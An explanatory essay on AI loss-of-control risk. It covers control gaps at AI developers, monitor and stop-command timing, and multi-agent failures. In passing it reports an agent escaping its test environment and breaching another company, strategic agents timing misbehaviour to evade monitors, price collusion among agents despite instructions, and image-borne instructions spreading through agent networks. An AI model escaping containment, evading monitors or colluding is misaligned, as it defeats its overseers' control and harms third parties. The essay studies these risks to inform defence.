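AI companies are often the first users of their own models, because they use the newest ones to write their software. A company in this position knows both the model and its surroundings, so it could complete every part of a safety claim, including who maintains each assumption. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this an outsider can piece together. It studies a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, inside an imaginary company based on the documents of real ones. The agent can change the company's shared code and may work alone for a whole day.

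### The imaginary developer

Carlucci and colleagues drew mainly on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which each company sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. They also used the companies' reports on particular models, the EU's AI Act, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models). They combined these sources into one account of who controls what.

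The account has 15 controllers. Five are AI systems, such as a model that monitors the agent. Four are automated barriers, such as a sandbox (a closed-off space where the agent's programs run). The other six are people, including the staff who review code. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, and a suspicious case takes about 30 minutes to reach a person. At Anthropic, people review roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week.

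Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities, since no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened and there is no agreed way to divide one into steps. They used three methods instead:

- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming, checks an early description of a system for missing parts of its control loops.
- **STPA** looks for unsafe control actions.
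- **FRAM**, Hollnagel's method, looks for ordinary variations in work that could add up to something dangerous.

Simon Mylius had already applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025, with a focus on the loss of a company's intellectual property.

### What counts as losing control

Carlucci and colleagues say people have lost control when they can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a stop button that works too slowly doesn't count as control.

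*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) had used a much broader definition, taken directly from STAMP, in which a controller keeps a system within its safety constraints and loses control if the system crosses one. Fillingham worked on both studies.

Some researchers use "loss of control" to mean a sudden escape by a powerful AI, and others use it to mean a slow decline in which people stop overseeing systems they depend on. The broad definition lets Barrett and colleagues analyse both in the same way. They go round the control loop and ask what could go wrong with the controller's rules, its process model, the sensors, the actuators and the controlled process. They supply prompts about AI for each part, and try them out on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

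The broader definition makes "loss of control" hard to distinguish from "accident", since every accident in STAMP involves inadequate control. Even an overflowing tank would count as loss of control. The narrower definition excludes a bad code change that a reviewer can still find and reverse, so it seems closer to what most people fear.

Barrett and colleagues limited their framework to one simple kind of control loop, so it doesn't yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The last case matters at AI developers, where an AI reviewer typically screens a change before a person approves it. The researchers don't try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than people.

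### Duties without an owner

Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies across 21 control relationships. The published documents cover barriers and monitors in some detail, but are much vaguer about who looks after them. Four duties have no named person or team:

- maintaining the rules on what the model may access
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, and writing quarterly summaries of it
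- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting serious incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies may have people in charge of all four without naming them publicly.

The documents describe a sandbox and a list of permitted commands as barriers, but they also leave out who decides what these barriers allow. Reviewers check one change at a time, so each exception can look harmless while the number of exceptions keeps growing. Alaska Airlines extended its greasing interval in much the same way.

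The third finding is that a senior safety officer may let staff use a model temporarily before its audit is complete, but nobody has the matching authority to reduce its use. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the study's list of control relationships gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment. However, no one is responsible for deciding in an emergency whether to pause a model that people are already using.

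Later documents partly fill that gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the most serious alerts go to the company's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. It had also just paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, so it had the authority to cut back. But the alerts go to three teams with no single owner, and Carlucci and colleagues list the danger that each controller assumes another will act, which is how the steelworks signal stayed broken.

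The sources also leave out OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which extends risk assessment to some internal uses of models. The 50 gaps are therefore best read as describing particular documents at a particular time.

### The stop command that comes too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simpler control structure in which safety staff, a software engineer and the agent all act, directly or indirectly, on the codebase. One unsafe control action is that the safety staff stop the agent only after it has done harm. This can happen without anything breaking, because the warning may be waiting in a queue or the company's decision procedure may take too long.

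The loop is fast enough only if

time to notice + time to alert + time to decide + time to halt < time until serious harm.

If it isn't, Carlucci and colleagues would have the company slow the agent down or hold back its output until the monitors catch up.

OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Control Room* introduced the system in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement OpenAI published later that month, on 18 November, includes it among safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

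*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are held in a temporary cache. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all the requests it covers until service returns.

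The 35 seconds cover only the last term on the left of the inequality. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish whether it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the total is

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds.

The 35-second halt accounts for about 1 percent of the total time, so making it instant would hardly help. An agent that changed something every two minutes would make about 30 more changes during the hour and at most one during the halt. The total also leaves out any time before the monitor notices a problem.

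Letting software make the decision would save most of the hour. OpenAI already does this in some cases. According to 凤凰网, its monitors can pause a job directly if the risk is high enough. A Japanese report on the November statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. But someone has to write such a rule in advance, so it works only for dangers that people have anticipated. For other dangers, the August procedure at least has a sensible default, which is to pause when in doubt.

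An alert also has to lead to action, because being able to halt a system quickly doesn't help if nobody gives the order. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) attributes OpenAI's new procedures partly to an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. Other software may already be using its faulty code. Stopping can cause new damage if the agent has deleted old records but not yet written their replacements. The computer at the English reactor froze the controls during a similarly unfinished operation. Engineers therefore need to work out what state a sudden stop would leave each kind of job in.

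### Safeguards that lose calibration

With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways a well-designed set of controls could get worse through ordinary work. They describe four.

Several safeguards can gradually weaken at the same time, because the same policies govern the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, and the same pressures act on all of them. Staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged as the workload grows. If reviewers can carefully examine 100 changes a day and agents start producing 400, reviewers can give only a quarter of them the same care, even though nobody has relaxed a rule. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives any company a continuing financial reason to reduce it.

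Replacing the model can immediately create a gap in an organization's safeguards, because staff tuned the monitors to the old model's behavior and the new model may behave differently or be capable of more. Shell had a similar problem when it changed catalysts at Moerdijk.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some evidence for this pattern. It describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved badly in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions. When the company replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The case shows that checks designed for earlier models can be a poor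 fit for a new one. It isn't an example of safeguards weakening while every part works, because the model itself misbehaved.

OpenAI now plans for some of these changes. In August, it judged that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Astra also had to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI thus treated a new model as one of Leveson's signposts, with a response planned in advance.

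The third pattern is that the agent's work gradually becomes part of the codebase's tests and documentation, which people use to judge its later work. If the agent consistently overlooks some kind of mistake, the tests may eventually miss it too.

In the fourth, the agent submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation tends to check whether the code matches it, instead of working out independently what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think this affects careful reviewers as well as rushed ones.

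All four patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues could not determine whether any of them is happening, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work and they had only documents about how the work is supposed to go. They also assumed that the agent is not trying to defeat the controls. A strategic agent could choose when to misbehave, so a monitor's average success rate would be a poor predictor of how well it would do against such an agent.

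The researchers acknowledge other limits. As with STPA generally, different analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios and another copy grouped them into a few dozen types, which may have influenced what the researchers considered. They dropped two patterns that did not hold up, one of which was ordinary software maintenance. They also declined to rank the dangers, because a ranking without operational data would look more precise than it was. A company with 50 gaps and a few dozen types of scenario therefore still has to decide which to address first.

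### What outsiders can check

Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report measurements regularly, such as the time from alert to intervention, the number of changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Developers would publish the totals and give an auditor the details in confidence. Current laws mostly require companies to publish their frameworks. These can show that a control exists, but not that it still works.

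Governments are controllers too, and they need feedback. After an OpenAI agent left its test environment and breached another company, lawmakers asked for the logs. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported in September that OpenAI had not sent them. It also described the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill then still in committee, which would let the US homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. The bill would create a new control action, but without logs, the secretary would have to rely on the company's account of what happened.

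A government's feedback loop is also slow. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A regulator can use these reports to prevent later incidents, but will usually receive them too late to stop the one being reported.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in other dangerous industries, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. A good safety case would also answer many of the questions from STECA, because it would have to state who is responsible for each assumption.

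### Driverless cars at a road closure

A regulator can directly observe some of the mistakes an AI system makes on public roads. Suppose a company runs driverless cars on city streets and freeways. Several drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt. The regulator bars the cars from freeways but lets them keep running on city streets.

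Suppose also that the company's cars have driven 200 million miles, with one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The record is compatible with the freeway incidents because the crash rate measures injuries, and the incidents caused none. If a car encounters a closure once every 100,000 miles, the company's cars have encountered 2,000. If they had driven into every one without hurting anybody, the injury rate would be the same. But a car inside a closed work zone is still in a hazardous state, because there may be workers on the road.

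The patrol officers are acting as controllers, and their control action is holding back traffic, which works only if every vehicle responds. A car that is excellent at avoiding collisions can still undermine how the police manage a road.

The cars may have done this because their sensors missed the cones, which would be a component failure. Their software may instead have had no suitable rule for a patrol car deliberately blocking the way, or the company may not have heard about the closure in time. Each problem would need a different solution, and the road authority might have to fix the last one.

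The regulator's response suits the problem. It removes the cars from the roads where they ignored a closure but leaves them on the streets, where removing them might cause more injuries if passengers switched to human drivers. The regulator in this example also has clear authority to reduce the use of a system already in operation, which Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the AI developers' documents.

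### What model evaluations could have found

A model evaluation gives a model tasks and scores what it does. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that model-level analysis alone would not have produced their findings. This is mostly right, though more so for some findings than others.

| Finding | Could a model evaluation have produced it? | How well established is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties with no named owner | No, because it concerns documents | Established for the documents studied, unknown inside the companies |
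| A stop command that can come too late | No, because most of the delay comes from alerts and decisions | Supported by OpenAI's own time limits, but how often it happens is unknown |
| Safeguards drifting together | No, because it depends on staff and workload | Conjecture |
| A new model that old safeguards don't fit | Partly, if testers include the safeguards | One company has reported something close to it |
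| Reviewers swayed by the agent's explanation | No, because it concerns the reviewers | Conjecture at AI developers |

Model evaluations can be expanded to cover more of the system around the model. Some developers already test a model together with its monitors by telling an agent to sabotage a task and checking whether the monitors detect it. After OpenAI staff saw failures in the company's long-running model, OpenAI turned them into evaluations. Analyzing the whole system can also help identify what to test, such as how a driverless car responds to a patrol car blocking the road. A model evaluation can then check that response often and with few resources.

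Developers could also test the two conjectures without waiting for an accident. They could give reviewers code with known flaws, attach the agent's explanation to a random half of it, and compare how many flaws the reviewers find in each half. To look for drift, they could plant the same number of problems in the normal workload every month and record how many monitors and reviewers catch.

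## Unsafe outcomes from agents that are each safe alone

Suppose two farms draw water from a reservoir that can supply 100 units an hour, and each farm uses an AI agent to run its irrigation. Each developer has proved that its agent never draws more than 60 units an hour. Either agent could run alone without trouble, but on a dry day both may try to draw their maximum, for a total of 120 units an hour, which is more than the reservoir can supply.

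Both proofs are correct. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the two draws, the developers proved

d₁ ≤ 60 and d₂ ≤ 60,

but the reservoir needs

d₁ + d₂ ≤ 100.

A limit of 60 on the first agent protects the reservoir only if d₂ ≤ 40. The first developer never stated that assumption, and the second agent doesn't guarantee it. The second proof leaves out the matching assumption about d₁. More testing of either agent alone would not reveal the problem, since neither breaks its limit. If the reservoir ran dry, that would be a component interaction accident with AI agents as the components.

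Agents that are safe alone can do harm together in at least four ways. They can compete for a shared resource, react to each other's reactions, send conflicting commands to one process, or all behave alike because they are copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can conflict, and agents that should compete can collude. The paper also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information and weak security.

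Under their scheme, the overdrawn reservoir is a failure to coordinate if one company owns both farms, and a conflict if rivals own them. A single owner can lower one of the limits, but rivals have to agree on whose limit to lower.

### Competition for a shared resource

Suppose drawing 10 extra units earns a farm $100 but does $150 of damage to the reservoir, and the two farms split that cost equally. Overdrawing earns a farm $100 and adds $75 to its costs, so it is $25 better off than if it hadn't overdrawn, whatever the other farm does. But if both overdraw, each gains $100 and pays $150, so both owners end up $50 worse off even though each agent served its owner's interest.

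Language models often fall into this trap. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of agents fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or ran polluting factories. Researchers tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. These results were published in 2024, so newer models may do better.

### Feedback between reactions

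In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. US regulators traced the trigger to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume was high although hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought, and the selling program's rule allowed it to sell more when volume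 was high.

A simplified model shows why nobody could find the danger in either program alone. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the investor sells changes hands k times within the minute. The volume in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09 × k × Vₜ₋₁.

If k is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If k is 12, then 0.09 × 12 = 1.08, which is more than 1, so the volume and the selling both keep growing until the investor runs out of contracts. The investor's program sets only the 9 percent, while k depends on everyone else's programs.

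CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, objected to the emphasis on one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale legitimate hedging and said it made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume. A share of the day's volume is a poor measure of selling pressure over a few minutes, but CME also pointed out that the market was already deteriorating. Later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

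Feedback can also do harm slowly. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing programs in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning $100 each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts every customer, it earns $160 (2,000 × $0.08). But if the rival's program matches the cut within minutes, each station still sells 1,000 litres and earns only $80. Fast reactions can therefore make price cuts unprofitable, even if neither owner intends to collude.

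Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that language-model agents acting as sellers could drift into keeping prices high even when they had no way to make a deal with each other. Telling the agents not to collude often did not stop them when nothing in the simulated market enforced the instruction.

### Conflicting commands to one process

On the night of 19 October 2025, a database service run by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, lost its internet addresses in one US region. The programs responsible were ordinary automation, but AI agents that share control of a process could make the same mistake. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened:

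1. One program regularly wrote new lists of addresses. Three independent copies of another program, called the Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS ran several copies so that the service would survive a breakdown.
2. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
3. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and started deleting old ones.
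4. The first Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old list, which was now the one in use. All the addresses vanished, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

The database service was disrupted for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the next afternoon. AWS calls the cause a latent defect, and the Enactor was arguably faulty, since its check failed. But the fault could do damage only with two Enactors, and the copies that protected AWS against a breakdown meant that more than one was issuing commands.

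A rule that works when everyone follows it can fail when some agents follow a different one. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with twice for models without this training.

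### Copies of one model

Suppose 20 copies of one agent share the 100 units, and each copy wants 10 units in a quarter of all hours, so average demand is 50 units. If the copies decide independently, demand exceeds 100 units in about 0.4 percent of hours. If they all react to the same weather forecast in the same way, all 20 want water at once in 25 percent of hours, and demand reaches 200 units.

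In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. Johnson calculated that when the resource was scarce, identical agents that learned from experience would do worst, because all seven could end up making the same choice.

Using different models did not solve the problem. In simulations with several small models, agents that learned and formed groups shared a resource with room for only one agent, and they overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. Some of these agents still won 84.2 percent of their rounds, and Johnson presents this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But the rules also gave a point to any agent that held back during an overload, so the winners must have earned most of their points by staying out.

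Johnson recommends cheap, identical agents when there is room for fewer than about half of them. The identical agents that did best in the comparison chose independently and at random, with odds set to match the capacity. But real copies that receive the same data may not act so independently. The simulations used very small models such as GPT-2, although Johnson reports that larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did even worse in the same game. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups can also be too cautious.

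Copies share weaknesses too. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach them all grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps reach a million.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

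Agents can also fail as a group when they work for the same owner toward the same goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as business consultants, for example advising a bank on how to raise its profits. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Excluding cases where an agent refused the job reduced the gap to 2.27. Refusing had little effect inside a team, because the other agents carried on and stopped emailing the one that refused. A language model gave the scores, but human raters who scored a sample found the same gap.

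Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, which would cost

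(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient.

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, wrote software that caught fewer sepsis cases than software written by a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points, or 16 of the 28 patients. It was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a team's good result on one task doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

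The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each programmer worked mostly on its own part. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program for safety problems. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This gave the team a controller for a constraint that no agent had been responsible for. The experiment is less informative about tasks where a design can be both safe and cheap, because a team that favoured cost in this experiment was still pursuing one of its stated goals.

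### Dividing up a shared constraint

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) offers a more formal remedy. A shield is software that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. A central shield could supervise every agent, but the agents would have to stay in contact with it. Separate shields avoid this but restrict the agents more. At the reservoir, each shield would have to allow for the other agent drawing 60 units, so it would limit its own agent to 40. Together, the two agents could then use at most 80 of the 100 units.

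Compositional shielding lets each shield rely on the other agents' obligations. Applied to the reservoir, it works like this:

1. Engineers state the shared constraint, d₁ + d₂ ≤ 100.
2. Software proposes an obligation for each agent, such as d₁ ≤ 60 and d₂ ≤ 40, and checks that the obligations together entail the constraint. They do, because 60 + 40 = 100.
3. The software checks that the agents can always keep these obligations. It starts with every possible state of the system and deletes any state where an obligation is already broken. It also deletes any state from which the shields cannot guarantee that the system stays among the remaining ones. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. If the starting state survives, the set of obligations is certified.
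4. Each agent gets its own list of permitted actions. Every combination of permitted actions is safe, so the agents don't need to communicate while they work, as long as each can tell which list currently applies to it.
5. During training, the software tries out different certified sets and favours those that give the team the best results.

The first agent may draw 60 only because the second must stay at or below 40. In harder problems the obligations are circular, so the software certifies them together, using the kind of step-by-step reasoning required for contracts with feedback loops.

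Limits of 40 and 60 would be equally safe, but if the second agent's limit rises to 60 before the first agent's drops to 40, they can draw 120 again. Adalat and colleagues allow agents to switch limits only between training episodes, when the system starts afresh.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks, each with two or three agents under its control.

| Task | Shared constraint | Can separate shields enforce it? | Sets of obligations considered | Sets certified |
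|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | Keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains on a single track | Never block each other permanently | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Gathering food | Never try to lift food without enough help | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connecting points on a grid | Keep reserved routes clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse robots | Make way for robots carrying requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |
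| Doors and pressure plates | Always leave the runner a way back | No | 2 | 1 |

In the last task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. A separate shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways because one of the agents holding them open might step off its plate. If those agents must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through safely.

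In the three tasks where separate shields could enforce the constraint, agents with the new shields earned more reward and approached the results of central control. The safety guarantee comes from a proof about a model of each task, so the reward comparison mainly measures how much useful behaviour the shields preserve. The tasks are small. The software searched 12,001 sets of obligations for just two controlled cars, and larger groups may need a better search method.

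### What the remedy needs

The certificate covers only the agents in the model. If a third farm connects to the reservoir and draws a single unit, limits of 60 and 40 no longer protect the reservoir. Klukas and Neary (2026) make a similar assumption in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*. Their method for dividing a team's task requires that any agent not taking part in the current step be able to stay idle without interfering with the others.

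Someone also has to know the capacity and keep the figure up to date. If a drought reduces the supply to 80 units, both agents can meet their obligations and still drain the reservoir.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the obligations. Adalat and colleagues controlled every agent in their simulations, so they could give each one a shield, but a farm that owns its agent could remove it.

### Agents with different owners

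In the earlier example, a farm gained $25 by overdrawing, so a rival has a reason to remove its own shield. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines agents working across organizations, warns that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't. It concludes that a shared governance framework has to enforce the controls. A fine of more than $25 would make overdrawing unprofitable if somebody measures what each farm takes.

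The reservoir's operator could more simply fit a valve to each farm's pipe and keep the limits from adding up to more than 100. The operator then doesn't have to trust the agents or know how they work, much as the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* protects a family's passport from a dishonest agent. A new farm gets water only after the operator reduces another farm's share. The farms still need agents that can cope when the valve limits their supply.

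An exchange can play a similar role in a market by halting trading, as one did during the Flash Crash. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such pauses in other critical systems, limit how many agents interact, or control when developers update their models. These measures need an authority with power over every participant, which may not exist when agents deal with each other directly or across borders.

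Collusion is harder to prevent because the people it harms are outside the group of agents. Farms can protect a reservoir by agreeing to limit their total draw, but petrol stations that agreed to limit their total sales would be running a cartel. Someone acting for the customers, such as a competition authority, therefore has to impose the constraint. This constraint is also harder to specify than a limit of 100 units, because the authority can observe the stations' margins but has to estimate what they would have been under real competition.
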